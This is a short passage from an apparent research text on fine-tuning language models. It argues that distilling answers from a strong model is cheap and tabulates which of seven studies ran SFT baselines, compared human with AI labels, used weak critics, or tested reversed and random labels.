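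Cost is a poor reason to skip SFT on a strong model's answers. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's maths solutions, answers to 60,000 prompts would cost about $140. Longer answers might cost several times as much.

| Study | SFT on a strong model's answers | Human and AI labels on the same pairs | Critic no stronger than the student | SFT on the chosen responses alone | Reversed or random labels |
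|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues (Zephyr) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tao and Li | No | Yes | Yes | Only as a first stage | Yes, for some pairs |
| Pan and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | No | Size rule instead of a critic | Yes | Reversed |
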